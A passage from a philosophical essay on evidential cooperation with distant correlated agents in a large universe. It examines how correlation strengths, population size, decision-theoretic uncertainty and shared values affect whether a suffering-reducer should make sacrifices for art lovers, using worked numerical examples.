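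Someone replying to the comment agrees that ECL often involves this kind of recursion but says it doesn't have to. In principle, one could practise ECL with a rock, which can't predict anyone, if one believed the rock was more likely to fall given one action than given another.

The rock example shows that the other party doesn't need a model of the decider, but she still needs one of the other party, because believing such a thing about a rock would take very good evidence. The commenter is right that the suffering reducer can't assume an existing correlation will survive. She has to consider whether the art lover also reasons about correlated choices, as Oesterheld's rule about reasons already required. She can answer that roughly from how agents like the art lover think, without simulating anyone, and it doesn't matter whether the art lover has ever wondered about her.

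So both kinds of cooperation require a reliable model, but this requirement is much harder to meet in acausal trade. If neither agent can predict the other, *R* is zero however willing both are to trade, but *C* can still be positive. In the earlier sampling illustration, *C* was highest before the player had observed anyone.

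## Adding up weak correlations over very many agents

The suffering reducer has so far compared her sacrifice with what a single art lover might do. Oesterheld's main reply to the objection that *C* is too small is that there are probably a great many art lovers. Even if only 0.01% of agents correlate with us, as in his earlier example, they might number a billion. If each of them is one percentage point more likely to cooperate given that we do, we should expect our cooperation to go with 10 million more cooperators. The uncorrelated majority may benefit from our sacrifice without giving anything in return, but this doesn't reduce the number of additional cooperators.

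The reply works only if the universe is very large. Nobody has found life beyond Earth, so Oesterheld relies on regions that we can't observe. He quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who calls an infinite universe the simplest and most popular cosmological model. There would also be enough civilisations if the universe expands and collapses in an endless cycle, or if it branches as in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics. Someone who thinks there is only a 50% chance of such a universe should expect 5 million more cooperators instead of 10 million, which makes little difference to the argument. Oesterheld thinks she should give the large universe extra attention, since her choice matters more there. But someone who cares about average welfare might give more attention to a small universe, because one person can change the average more there.

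### Voting in a safe state

Elections are the usual earthly example of weak correlations adding up. In *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, Daisy is a much better presidential candidate than Donald, and voting means missing a couple of hours of work. In a state like New Jersey, where forecasters give Daisy more than a 99% chance of winning, one more vote will almost certainly not change the result. Even in a swing state, an optimistic estimate of one voter's chance of deciding the election is about one in ten million. A causalist in New Jersey should therefore stay at work. An evidentialist there can reason that whatever moves her to vote will also move similar people in swing states, so Daisy is more likely to win given that the evidentialist votes.

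One objection is that polls already give voters most of the information their own choice could provide. The manuscript's reply is that polls often leave the result in doubt and can also reveal how similar other voters are. The earlier sampling model gives a rough estimate of the remaining correlation. A voter who has seen a poll of 1,000 people like her has a *C* of about 0.001 with the next such person. With ten million such people in closely fought states, she should still expect about 10,000 more of them to vote if she votes than if she doesn't.

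Those 10,000 people will each miss a couple of hours of work too. If she cares about their time as much as her own, she has to weigh Daisy's better prospects against 20,000 lost hours instead of two. Oesterheld's 10 million extra cooperators also give something up, and some of them may give up things the decider values.

### Counting what one's own side gives up

There are presumably other suffering reducers. When one of them spends her effort on art instead, the universe contains more suffering, which the first suffering reducer minds wherever it happens. Her own cooperation is therefore evidence that agents who share her values are preventing less suffering, as well as evidence that agents with other values are preventing more.

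Suppose *n* other agents share her values and *n* agents have different ones. Each cooperator gives up *l* units by her own standards and produces *g* units by the standards of the other group. Let *C*(same) be the suffering reducer's correlation with each agent who shares her values, and *C*(different) her correlation with each agent who doesn't. If she cooperates, she should expect *n* × *C*(different) more cooperators in the other group, each worth *g* to her. She should also expect *n* × *C*(same) more in her own group, each costing her *l*, in addition to the *l* she gives up herself. She should therefore cooperate if

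*n* × *g* × *C*(different) > *l* × (1 + *n* × *C*(same))

Let *l* be 1, *g* be 6, *C*(different) be 0.01 and *C*(same) be 0.02:

| *n* | Expected gain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 1.02 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 6 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 20,001 |

She should cooperate if *n* is above 25. With only one other agent and a *C* of 0.01, the benefit would have to be more than 100 times the cost, but here 6 times is enough.

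When *n* is large, the unit she gives up herself hardly matters. Everything else grows in proportion to *n*, so the condition becomes

*g* ÷ *l* > *C*(same) ÷ *C*(different)

When *n* is large enough, only the ratio of the two correlations matters. If both were a thousand times weaker, *n* would have to exceed 25,000 instead of 25, which is still tiny for a large universe. But if *C*(same) were 0.07 and *C*(different) stayed at 0.01, the expected cost would exceed the expected gain for every *n*, and each additional pair of agents would make cooperating worse. Large numbers of agents can therefore make up for weak correlations, but not if the correlation with agents on the decider's own side is too much stronger than the correlation with the others, as DiGiovanni suspects it is.

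Not knowing *C* can also matter less here. Under the maximality rule, credences from 0.0001 to 0.1 left the suffering reducer free to keep her unit or give it up. In a large enough universe with the same range of credences, and with *g* at 6 and *l* at 1, she would have to cooperate if the ratio of correlations were between, say, 1 and 4 for every credence in her set. If the ratios ran from 1 to 20, or if the set included a *C*(different) of exactly zero, she could again do either.

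### When more agents do not help

A large population isn't enough by itself. Oesterheld works through a case in which *n* agents, whose choices are perfectly correlated, each choose between producing *a* units for their own values and *b* units for each of *k* agents picked at random. Helping one of these agents makes no difference to the others. If everyone cooperates, each agent has a *k*/*n* chance of being among the beneficiaries of any one cooperator, and there are *n* cooperators, so each expects *k* × *b*. They should cooperate if

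*k* × *b* > *a*

If *k* is 1, each agent should help a stranger whenever she can do more for the stranger's values than for her own. The population size, *n*, cancels out because a larger population has more cooperators but also more agents for them to help.

Adding more weakly correlated agents doesn't always raise the expected return from cooperating. Suppose each agent has unique values, each cooperator helps one stranger, and *C* is 0.01 with everyone. If there are a million other agents, the suffering reducer should expect 10,000 more cooperators if she cooperates, each with a one in a million chance of picking her. Her expected return is 0.01 × *b*, the same as with one other agent. This case is an exception to Oesterheld's expectation that many weak correlations have similar implications to a few perfect ones.

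Large numbers of agents help only if many of them share the same values. An art lover who relieves some suffering benefits every suffering reducer in the universe at once, so she doesn't have to choose among them. The *n* in the suffering reducer's condition is therefore the number of agents with each kind of values, and a universe of a trillion agents who all wanted different things would not meet the condition.

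### Paperclips and staples

The other side has to find the exchange worthwhile too. In Finnveden's example, Alice wants paperclips and Bob wants staples. When each had a correlation of 0.1 with the other, they could not find a deal, because the product of their correlations and their ratios of gain to loss was 0.06 and had to exceed 1.

Finnveden then supposes that the universe contains huge numbers of agents exactly like Alice and huge numbers exactly like Bob. The correlation between the groups is still 0.1, and the correlation within each group is 0.2. In the first case, the two groups are the same size. Each Alice gives up one paperclip to make six staples, and each Bob gives up *k* staples to make *k* paperclips.

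- For an Alice, 0.1 × *k* must exceed 0.2 × 1, so *k* must be above 2.
- For a Bob, 0.1 × 6 must exceed 0.2 × *k*, so *k* must be below 3.

If *k* is 2.5, both sides expect to gain. The general test multiplies the two conditions together:

(0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2) = 1.5

This is above 1, so a deal is possible. If there were ten times as many Alices as Bobs, *k* would have to lie between 20 and 30, but the product would still be 1.5. The number of agents therefore affects the terms of a deal but not whether one is possible. If the correlation within each group were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the product would be about 0.67, and no deal would be possible however many agents there were.

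The calculation assumes that all the Alices are in the same situation as each other, that the same is true of the Bobs, and that everyone knows this. Disagreement about their relative numbers could ruin the deal. Finnveden notes that agents may take their own existence as evidence that their kind is common. If the Alices think they outnumber the Bobs two to one, they will want *k* to be above 4. If the Bobs think the reverse, they will want it below 1.5. He is optimistic that agents could still cooperate despite a fair amount of uncertainty and variation, though fair terms would be harder to find.

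### When the players' own lives are at stake

Christiano applies similar reasoning to his wormhole game. Suppose pairs of civilisations play it throughout a very large universe. The decider's correlation with each player, *C*, and her kindness towards that player, *K*, vary between players, and E[ ] is the average over all players.

If the decider cooperates, she should expect an extra fraction E[*C*] of players to do so. Their opponents avoid a 2% risk of death, and since the opponents are a random selection of players, this is worth 2% × E[*C*] × E[*K*] to her per player. The cooperators themselves take a 1% risk. They are disproportionately the people who correlate with her, so their risk costs her 1% × E[*CK*], where *CK* is each player's *C* multiplied by the value she places on that player. She should cooperate if

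2 × E[*C*] × E[*K*] > E[*CK*]

If she cares about everyone equally, E[*CK*] is the same as E[*C*] × E[*K*], so she should cooperate however small *C* is. Now suppose she cares fully about 10% of players and not at all about the rest, with whom her *C* is 0.01:

| *C* with the players she cares about | 2 × E[*C*] × E[*K*] | E[*CK*] | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0022 | 0.0020 | Cooperate |
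| 0.05 | 0.0028 | 0.0050 | Defect |

In the second case, the extra cooperators include too many of the people whose deaths she would mind. Christiano concludes that players who mostly care about people other than themselves may have a strong reason to cooperate in a large universe, while those who mostly care about observers very similar to themselves have a much weaker reason.

### A near certainty or a long shot

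Many people distrust arguments that multiply a tiny number by an enormous one. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises a reward so large that even a minute chance he is honest seems to justify handing over the wallet. This looks like a bad way to reason because the victim will almost certainly get nothing in return.

Oesterheld replies that cooperation with distant agents is usually different, because the reward is likely. He compares it to a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. Any particular ball is very unlikely to be blue, but the box almost certainly contains at least several hundred blue ones. Similarly, if our cooperating gives each of a billion agents an independent 1% chance of switching from defecting to cooperating, almost certainly between 9.98 and 10.02 million of them will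 switch.

The weak point is the assumption of independence. Suppose instead there is a 1% chance that our choice is linked to the choices of all billion agents and a 99% chance that it is linked to none of them. The expected number of extra cooperators is still 10 million, but the sacrifice will probably achieve nothing.

The suffering reducer's earlier estimate of 0.0118, which included an 89% credence that there was no link, could be read either way. If the credences behind it describe differences among a billion art lovers, she can be almost sure of about 11.8 million more cooperators. If they describe her uncertainty about a single fact that holds for all art lovers, there is an 89% chance that her choice makes no difference to what any of them can be expected to do.

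The uncertainty is probably partly separate for each agent and partly shared. Art lovers differ in mood and upbringing, but the argument for cooperation could well appeal to most evolved minds or to very few. Oesterheld's comparison with the box therefore makes success look more certain than it is. Still, an 11% chance of a very large benefit is far higher than the chance that a mugger will keep his promise, and people fund research at worse odds. The comparison with Pascal's mugging is fair only if she thinks the chance of any link at all is tiny.

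Some philosophers would accept even very long shots. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that it is better to let tiny probabilities of enormous value decide one's choices than to accept the implications of refusing, such as an absurd sensitivity to tiny changes in the gambles on offer. Others are *risk-averse*, meaning that they would give up some expected value to make a good result more certain. *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that, given plausible assumptions about the world, evidentialists cannot be risk-averse when making moral decisions.

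For example, a cautious person may prefer a sure 1 unit to a 10% chance of 12. But suppose a million agents face the same choice, with independent gambles, and all decide as she does. She is then choosing between a certain total of 1 million units and a total very close to 1.2 million, and even a cautious person would take the second. The risks average out only because the gambles are independent, so adding more agents doesn't reduce a doubt that applies to all of them at once.

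### The Evidentialist's Wager

One such doubt is whether EDT is correct. If it isn't, a billion correlated agents give the suffering reducer no more reason to cooperate than one does. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist who is unsure between EDT and CDT should usually follow EDT, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be right. Correlated agents raise the stakes if EDT is correct, but not if CDT is.

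The paper's main example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the payoffs are lives saved. The first box contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. The second contains ten doses, but only if a 99% accurate predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box. Under EDT, taking only the second box saves an expected 9.9 lives and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both saves 1 more life than taking only the second.

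Suppose the agent has only 1% credence in EDT and weights each theory's stakes by her credence in it. EDT's 8.8 lives then count for 0.088 and CDT's single life for 0.99, so she should take both boxes. To reverse this, the stakes under EDT would have to be 11.25 times as high. Each perfectly correlated copy facing the same choice would add 8.8 lives, so 10.25 copies would be enough. With a correlation of 1%, she would need 1,025 agents. MacAskill and colleagues consider that number very modest, since by one estimate Earth alone could support 10,000 trillion future lives.

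The same weighting applies to the suffering reducer's example, where *n* had to exceed 25. If her credence in EDT is *p*, the threshold rises to 25 ÷ *p*. At a credence of 10% she needs more than 250 agents of each kind, and at 1% more than 2,500. Doubts about EDT could easily rule out a sacrifice in the two-player game, but in a large universe they hardly matter unless her credence in EDT is extremely low.

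The wager assumes that people should hedge when they are unsure which decision theory is right. In support, MacAskill and colleagues imagine a book from the year 10,000 that settles the question and sells for $5. Someone facing the boxes of medicine should surely buy it, but if she were certain of either theory she would have no reason to, because she would already know which boxes to take. Intuitions about Newcomb's problem also seem to depend on the stakes. If one box may hold a million doses and the other holds a stick of gum, taking both for the gum looks foolish even to many people who otherwise lean towards CDT.

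Someone unsure between EDT and CDT will presumably also be unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge for hedging, and defend only the claim that if one ought to hedge, one should generally do what EDT recommends.

The wager does resemble Pascal's mugging when credence in EDT is extremely low. Someone whose credence is one in a billion needs more than 25 billion agents of each kind, and a large universe may well contain them. But she would be acting on a theory she is almost certain is false, and adding more agents would not reduce that doubt. The resemblance is weaker at a credence of 10%, which is hard to call too high given how divided decision theorists are.

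### Infinite worlds

If the universe is infinite, it probably contains infinitely many agents of each kind. In ordinary arithmetic, the total number of doses is the same whether infinitely many patients receive ten each or one each. EDT would then seem indifferent between the two choices, and the suffering reducer would have no reason to prefer widespread cooperation to widespread defection.

MacAskill and colleagues answer with a rule that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed, which they call Expected Catching Up. It compares acts over larger and larger regions centred on the agent. One act is better than another if it has the higher expected value in every region beyond some size. In the suffering reducer's example, cooperating has the higher expected value in every region that contains more than 25 agents of each kind, as long as the two kinds stay equally common. The rule also supports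 the wager. As the regions expand, the stakes under EDT grow without limit while the stakes under CDT stay the same, so even a tiny credence in EDT is eventually enough.

The rule is awkward because its result depends on where people are. Suppose cooperating comes out ahead in some world, but we then rearrange the inhabitants so that those who lose are always closer to the agent than those who gain. The result can reverse even though nobody's welfare has changed. This conflicts with the *Pareto principle*, under which two worlds containing the same people are equally good if each person is equally well off in both. The philosopher Amanda Askell has shown that anyone who accepts this principle and some other plausible assumptions must also accept that a great many infinite worlds can't be compared.

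MacAskill and colleagues conclude that people who want to avoid such widespread incomparability will probably accept a view that supports the wager. Oesterheld expects that a solution to these puzzles will preserve most of what holds in finite worlds. This is a reasonable hope, since infinite worlds cause trouble for ordinary altruism too. But they may cause more trouble for cooperation with distant agents, because the Pareto principle can still favour an act that helps someone and harms nobody, while cooperation across an infinite universe leaves some people worse off to benefit others. The principle alone doesn't settle whether that is an improvement.

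### Agents who do the opposite

So far *C*(different) has been small but positive. If it were negative, cooperating would be evidence that the art lovers defect, and in a larger universe it would be evidence of more defections. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* describes an undecided voter who chooses more or less at random and finds that she always backs the loser. Under EDT, she should vote for Donald if she wants his opponent, Daisy, to win.

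Oesterheld doubts that many agents' choices are negatively correlated with ours. Some eccentrics may reason as we do and then reverse the conclusion, but this gives them no evolutionary advantage. An agent might try to create a negative correlation, so that its own defection would be evidence that others cooperate. It would then have to find out what they do and do the opposite, which would commit it to cooperating whenever they defected. If it resembles the others, its plan is also evidence that they are making similar plans, and otherwise it gains nothing that it couldn't get by simply defecting.

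The amount of negative correlation in a group is also mathematically limited. If one voter always votes the opposite way from nine others, those nine all vote alike, so each of them is positively correlated with eight people and negatively with one.

Oesterheld makes the limit precise using *covariance*, a measure of how far two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Count each agent's choice as 1 if she cooperates and 0 if she defects. The variance of the total number of cooperators is the sum of the *n* individual variances, each at most 1/4, plus the covariances of all *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Since a variance can't be negative, the average covariance between two agents must be at least

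−1 ÷ (4(*n* − 1))

The upper limit on the covariance is 1/4, whatever the size of the group. If each agent is 50% likely to cooperate, *C* is four times the covariance. In a group of a billion, an average agent's cooperation can then be evidence of at most one fewer cooperator among the others, but of up to a billion more. Unless we have reason to think we are unusual, the possible gains from positive correlation are far greater than the possible losses from negative correlation. Oesterheld suggests that this could justify acting as if positive correlations predominate, though he isn't sure the argument works.

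His limit applies to the whole population, so it does not rule out the worst case for the suffering reducer, in which *C*(same) is 1 and *C*(different) is −1. This case occurs if all suffering reducers choose alike, all art lovers choose alike, and each group always does the opposite of the other. If the groups are the same size, the average covariance is then exactly the minimum that the limit allows.

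Something like this can happen in elections. If Daisy's tax plans bring out her supporters and her opponents in equal numbers, a vote for her is no evidence that she will win. It is harder to see why this would happen between art lovers and suffering reducers, since an argument that persuades one side to accept a favourable exchange would not obviously put off the other. The possibility gives the suffering reducer a reason to lower her estimate of *C*(different) somewhat, but not to expect it to be negative.

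### Evil twins

A distant agent could also reason exactly as the decider does but want the opposite. MacAskill and colleagues describe a donor whose evil twin faces a Newcomb problem of his own. She gives her winnings to an effective charity. He gives his, which are half the size of hers, to an organisation that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. Without him, taking one box is worth $9,600 more than taking both under EDT. Because he will choose as she does, the advantage falls to $4,800, less than the $10,000 at stake under CDT. If she had enough evil twins, taking both boxes would be better under EDT.

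They reply that, among the vast number of agents who may exist, it would be "a rather striking coincidence" if good and evil twins cancelled out, and that the stakes will be higher under EDT whichever kind is more common. This reply isn't enough, because the stakes depend on what the decider believes. Suppose she is sure that 60% of the twins are of one kind, but thinks either kind is equally likely to be the majority. The expected effects then cancel, even though she knows that one kind outnumbers the other.

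She can break the tie because she has at least two reasons to expect more good twins than evil ones. She is herself an example of an agent with her way of reasoning and her values, and she knows of no agent who reasons the same way but has the opposite values. Evolved creatures also probably tend to prefer happiness to suffering, so agents who want as much suffering as possible should be rare.

Evil twins threaten the suffering reducer's kind of cooperation less than they threaten the wager. Suppose her twin wants as much suffering as possible. If he cooperates, he gives up a chance to cause suffering and produces art instead, which benefits her. The risk is that the art lovers will help him in return. If the art lovers divided their efforts equally between relieving suffering and causing it, their cooperation would be worth nothing to her, however strongly their choices correlated with hers.

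## Judging whether correlated agents want different things

In a large enough universe, a weak correlation doesn't rule out the sacrifice, but a correlation that is much stronger with one side than the other can. If the suffering reducer's choice correlates mainly with the choices of other suffering reducers, she should expect many of them to give up what she wants and few art lovers to reciprocate, however many agents there are.

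### The break-even ratio

Suppose there are a million suffering reducers and a million art lovers, and each can give up 1 unit of what she values to produce 6 units for the other side. Let *C*(same), the correlation with each agent who shares one's values, be 0.12. If the suffering reducer cooperates, she should expect about 120,000 more suffering reducers to cooperate, which costs her values 120,000 units. What she should expect in return depends on *C*(different), her correlation with each art lover:

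| *C*(different) | Share of *C*(same) | Expected gain | Benefit needed for each unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1/2 | 360,000 | more than 2 |
| 0.02 | 1/6 | 120,000 | more than 6 |
| 0.012 | 1/10 | 72,000 | more than 10 |
| 0.0012 | 1/100 | 7,200 | more than 100 |

She gains overall if *C*(different) is more than one sixth of *C*(same). If it is only one tenth, she should expect a net loss of 48,000 units, and cooperating would be worthwhile only if the benefit were more than ten times what she gives up. The art lovers can do the same calculation from their side.

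How lopsided the correlation can be before cooperation stops being worthwhile therefore depends on the payoffs. In the original example, the suffering reducer gives up 1 unit to produce 100, so she should cooperate even if she correlates 50 times more strongly with her own side than with the art lovers.

### The argument from shared origins

Jim Buhler accepts that, in theory, anyone should cooperate with distant agents in this way, but he denies that this should change what humans do. His example is Alice, a young woman who wants to spend her career preventing suffering on a vast scale and has just come across the argument for cooperation.

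Alice might hope that the agents whose decisions are linked to hers are a fair sample of everyone who is willing to cooperate on these grounds. Most of them would then want different things from her, and she could learn what they want by working out what such cooperators want in general. Buhler thinks that Oesterheld takes this for granted, and argues against it as follows:

1. When two agents' decisions are linked, the link most likely comes from a shared origin, such as shared genes, experiences or mental architecture. It is less likely that they developed separately and happened to end up alike.
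2. An origin that shapes how agents decide probably also has a large influence on what they value.
3. So the agents linked to Alice are not a fair sample of all cooperators.

He bases the first premise on his comparison with animals that look alike, whose resemblance comes from common descent much more often than from convergent evolution. He expects convergence to be even rarer for decisions, because agents' choices are linked only if the agents share so much of their reasoning and evidence.

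Alice could make the weaker claim that her linked agents with different values are a fair sample of cooperators. Buhler replies that even these agents must have arrived at their way of deciding by one of a few narrow routes. It would be surprising if agents were equally likely to take those routes whatever their values. Alice would also need to know how many of her linked agents have different values, and Buhler knows of no way to estimate that.

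Alice could also try to trace the routes themselves and predict what values each one produces. He considers this hopeless without extremely accurate simulations, which would probably take more resources than she could gain from the exchange. A rough attempt would be worse than none, since there are many more ways to promote something nobody wants than to promote what her linked agents want. He concludes that Alice should act as if she had never heard of ECL.

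### Relations and strangers

Buhler also relies on his bet about Alice before and after lunch. He is right that her earlier self is more likely than a random cooperator elsewhere to decide as she does, but this compares her earlier self with only one stranger. The premise is that *most* of the agents linked to her share her origin, and whether that is true also depends on how many strangers there are.

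Animals are a misleading guide here because they all have common ancestors. Agents in regions that have never exchanged a signal have none, so a distant agent can "share" Alice's origin only if its own is just like hers, which is presumably very rare. (Agents in different Everett branches are an exception, since the branches have a common past.)

Suppose that for each distant agent with an origin like Alice's, there are a million strangers, half of whom share her values. Call the first agent her relation. Suppose he wants what she wants and has a 60% chance of being linked to her. The number of linked agents she should expect, for each relation, is:

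| Chance of a link with each stranger | Linked agents who share her values | Linked agents who don't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.6 | 5 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.65 | 0.05 | 13 |

In the first two rows, most of Alice's linked agents are strangers, so the premise is false even though she would win the bet. She should give up 1 unit if she can produce 6 for others by doing so. In the third row, the premise is true, and she should keep her unit.

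These figures are invented, and Buhler could say that a link with a stranger is far less likely than one in 10 million. His three conditions for a link are demanding, and he thinks small differences easily break one. But he then needs the chance of a link to be small enough to outweigh the large number of strangers, and comparing Alice with one stranger doesn't show that.

The second premise is more convincing, but it doesn't imply that relations want the same things. Humans share an origin and still disagree about how much art, suffering and freedom matter. If one in ten of Alice's relations loved art instead, and was just as likely to be linked to her, the ratio in the third row would fall from 13 to 5.4, so the sacrifice would be worthwhile again at 6 to 1.

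The conclusion is also weaker than it looks. Even if linked agents aren't a fair sample of cooperators, they may still want different things than Alice does. That leaves her with the practical difficulty of not knowing whom to help. Her own side would give up payoffs for nothing only if the stronger claim were true, that linked agents mostly want what she wants.

In a footnote, Buhler concedes that the gains might be fairly large even if very few linked agents have different values, as long as the total number of linked agents is enormous. This concedes too much if those agents are few because the correlation with the other side is weak, since the costs grow along with the gains. He is right if they are few because few agents hold other values at all, since the smaller side can then contribute more per agent, as the makers of staples could in Finnveden's example.

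### When values enter into the decision

Buhler considers his essay superseded by DiGiovanni's, which he says makes the same case better. DiGiovanni doubts that accepting a non-causal decision theory should lead humans or early AI systems to pursue a compromise with agents who decide similarly, and he thinks the same probably holds for advanced superintelligences. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. In a later note, he said his case "basically holds up", though he considers other subjects more important.

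Buhler relies on human moodiness, which would hardly support a doubt that extends to superintelligences. A more general reason for the same conclusion is that an agent's values may affect her decision directly. For example, a suffering reducer may hesitate because the suffering she would leave in place is urgent, which would not matter to an art lover. By Oesterheld's rule about reasons, a choice based on that urgency is evidence about other suffering reducers but not about art lovers.

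Suppose that the general argument for cooperation contributes 0.01 to her correlation with everyone, and that reasons specific to her values add 0.02 to her correlation with her own side. *C*(same) is then 0.03 and *C*(different) is 0.01, a ratio of 3. For the ratio to exceed 6, the specific reasons would have to contribute more than five times as much as the general argument. This is quite possible for a choice about one particular project. It's less likely if she is deciding only whether favourable exchanges are worth making, because she then has less need to consult her values.

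Whether being "much more correlated" with one's own side defeats the case for the sacrifice therefore depends on how much more. At 6 to 1, a correlation three times as strong would not be enough, but one thirty times as strong would be.

### Whether values and ways of deciding vary independently

Oesterheld argues that correlated agents can want different things. He considers an objection from moral realism, the view that there are moral facts as real as scientific ones. If every rational agent eventually discovers these facts, perhaps everyone who finds the right decision theory also ends up with the right values, which would leave nobody with different values to cooperate with.

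He has three replies. Agents don't need the correct decision theory to cooperate, because several rival theories recommend it. People who agree about decision theory also don't seem to converge on values. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, both think that non-causal considerations matter, but they want significantly different things.

His third reply is that a decision theory tells an agent how to achieve her goals, whatever they are. He imagines a donation game between twenty sadists who reason alike, care only about torturing people, and play for hours with a victim instead of dollars. Each sadist who cooperates should expect the others to cooperate too, which brings her more hours of torture. By her own standards, she should therefore cooperate, although anyone decent would want all twenty to defect.

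This shows that *C*(different) can be positive, but not how often it is. Oesterheld grants that values and decision procedures may well be correlated in practice, but thinks it very unlikely that the link is strong enough to make cooperation much less important. This is where he and DiGiovanni really differ.

Oesterheld looked for evidence in David Bourget and David Chalmers's survey of philosophers, checking which views go with each answer to Newcomb's problem. The links he found were weak. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, taking one box had a correlation of 0.15 with describing one's work as Wittgensteinian and 0.139 with rejecting physicalism about the mind. Taking both boxes had a correlation of 0.125 with atheism and 0.128 with not being a communitarian. He adds that taking both boxes is slightly more common among the philosophers he otherwise agrees with.

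Suppose there are two equally common sets of values and two equally common decision procedures, and that agents' choices are linked only if they follow the same procedure. If the correlation between values and procedures is 0.15, 57.5% of those who share a typical agent's values also share her procedure, compared with 42.5% of those with the other values. The ratio of *C*(same) to *C*(different) is therefore only about 1.35. The correlation would have to reach 0.71 for the ratio to reach 6.

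But this reassurance disappears if the relevant procedure is rare. Suppose there are 10,000 people, half of them suffering reducers and half art lovers, and 200 of them would decide about the sacrifice in the way our suffering reducer does. If 198 of the 200 are suffering reducers and 2 are art lovers, the correlation between values and procedure is only 0.14, yet her *C*(same) is 99 times her *C*(different). One-boxing is common among philosophers, but few people work through the argument for distant cooperation in any particular way. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the ratio she needs. Many of the answers it recorded also concern metaphysics and logic instead of what people want.

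### A guess of one third

Finnveden expects *C*(different) to be smaller than *C*(same), because agents should generally correlate more with those who resemble them, but he allows that the reverse can hold for one side of an exchange. Suppose that 1% of Alice's side and 50% of Bob's follow EDT, and that any two evidentialists have a *C* of 0.1 while nobody else's choices are linked. An evidentialist on Alice's side then has an average *C* of 0.001 with her own side and 0.05 with Bob's, so she correlates 50 times more strongly with the agents who don't share her values.

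An evidentialist on Bob's side has the reverse problem, with an average *C* of 0.05 on his own side and 0.001 on hers. The two ratios cancel when multiplied. Finnveden is fairly convinced that the product of *C*(different) ÷ *C*(same) for the two sides is below 1 in all reasonable situations, though he hasn't worked out exactly what would guarantee it. If the ratio is one third on both sides, the product is one ninth, so the two sides' benefit-to-cost ratios must multiply to more than 9. Ratios of 6 and 2 would be enough, but 6 and 1 would not.

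Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* roughly estimates how much a person should value helping a randomly chosen civilisation by 1 unit, compared with helping her own values by 1 unit. Let *f* be the average overlap between her values and those of other civilisations, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Let *a* be her average correlation with other civilisations, weighted towards those whose values overlap with hers, and let *b* be the same average weighted towards those whose values don't.

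If there are *N* civilisations and she helps a random one, she should expect *N* × (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*) others to do likewise, and each of their acts is worth *f* to her. If she instead helps her own values by *x* units, the others also help themselves, which is worth *x* × *Nfa* to her because of the overlap. The two options are equally good when

*x* = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *b* ÷ *a*

The first term is what she would care about anyway, and the second is what correlation adds. To estimate *f*, Finnveden gives a one-third chance to ending up with simple values that a third of civilisations share, and a two-thirds chance to ending up with complex values that overlap by 10%. This makes *f* about 0.18. He feels "pretty clueless" about *b* ÷ *a* and guesses one third. Other guesses give:

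| *b* ÷ *a* | Value of helping a random civilisation by 1 unit | Increase due to correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.6 times |
| 1/3 | 0.45 | 2.5 times |
| 1/10 | 0.26 | 1.5 times |
| 1/100 | 0.19 | 1.05 times |

Finnveden calls his numbers terrible and suspects that with more thought he would settle on an increase of between 1.5 and 10 times. At a ratio of one third, correlation matters more than the agent's existing concern for others' values, while at one hundredth it adds almost nothing. There is little evidence for either figure, but someone who guesses one third at least accepts that the dependence between values and decisions is real, without assuming that it is overwhelming.

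### Averaging over both theories

Someone who can't decide between Buhler's view and Oesterheld's should average the correlations they imply rather than the ratios, because her expected gains and losses depend on the correlations. Suppose the suffering reducer is 80% confident in the shared-origin view, on which *C*(same) is 0.02 and *C*(different) is 0.0002. She gives the other 20% to the view that values make no difference, on which both are 0.02. The average of the ratios is about 80, which would rule out the sacrifice at 6 to 1. But her average *C*(same) is 0.02 and her average *C*(different) is 0.0042, a ratio of only 4.8, so she should cooperate. With these correlations, a 16% chance that values make no difference is enough to justify cooperating.

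The result depends on *C*(same) being equally high on both views. If it isn't, the view with the stronger correlations counts for more, whichever side it favours. For example, if shared origins produce strong correlations, *C*(same) might be 0.2 on the first view and 0.02 on the second. With *C*(different) still a hundredth of *C*(same) on the first view, her averages are 0.164 and 0.0056, a ratio of 29, so she should keep her unit.

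The same point weakens another argument for cooperating. Treutlein has proposed acting as if correlations with agents other than exact copies are high, because one's choice matters more if they are. A reader of Finnveden's essay objects that those agents might still share one's values. Raising *C*(same) and *C*(different) by the same factor would leave their ratio unchanged, so the proposal gives the suffering reducer no reason to pay for art unless it is a reason to assume a higher correlation with art lovers in particular.

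### Values that nobody else shares

The risk that one's own side bears the loss arises only for values that other agents can share. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) distinguishes idiosyncratic goods, which matter only to the person who funds them, from consensus goods, which many agents value at least a little. In its example, each agent can spend her resources on either simulations of herself or happy civilisations, and she cares a thousand times more about the simulations.

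If she pays for the civilisations, other agents who correlate with her do the same, and she values what they fund. They also fund fewer simulations of themselves, but she doesn't mind that unless they are her exact copies. She should therefore pay if more than a thousand correlated agents share her consensus values for each one who shares her idiosyncratic values. Agents who correlate more strongly with her should count for more. If she cares only about her own consumption, nobody else shares her idiosyncratic values, and even a correlation of 1% could be enough when there are very many agents.

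This helps partly selfish people more than it helps the suffering reducer, because her aims are impartial and other suffering reducers give up exactly what she wants. For goals that others could share, Forethought notes that its authors disagree about how closely values and decision procedures are linked in practice, and so about how much an agent stands to gain.

### Evidence that would narrow the range

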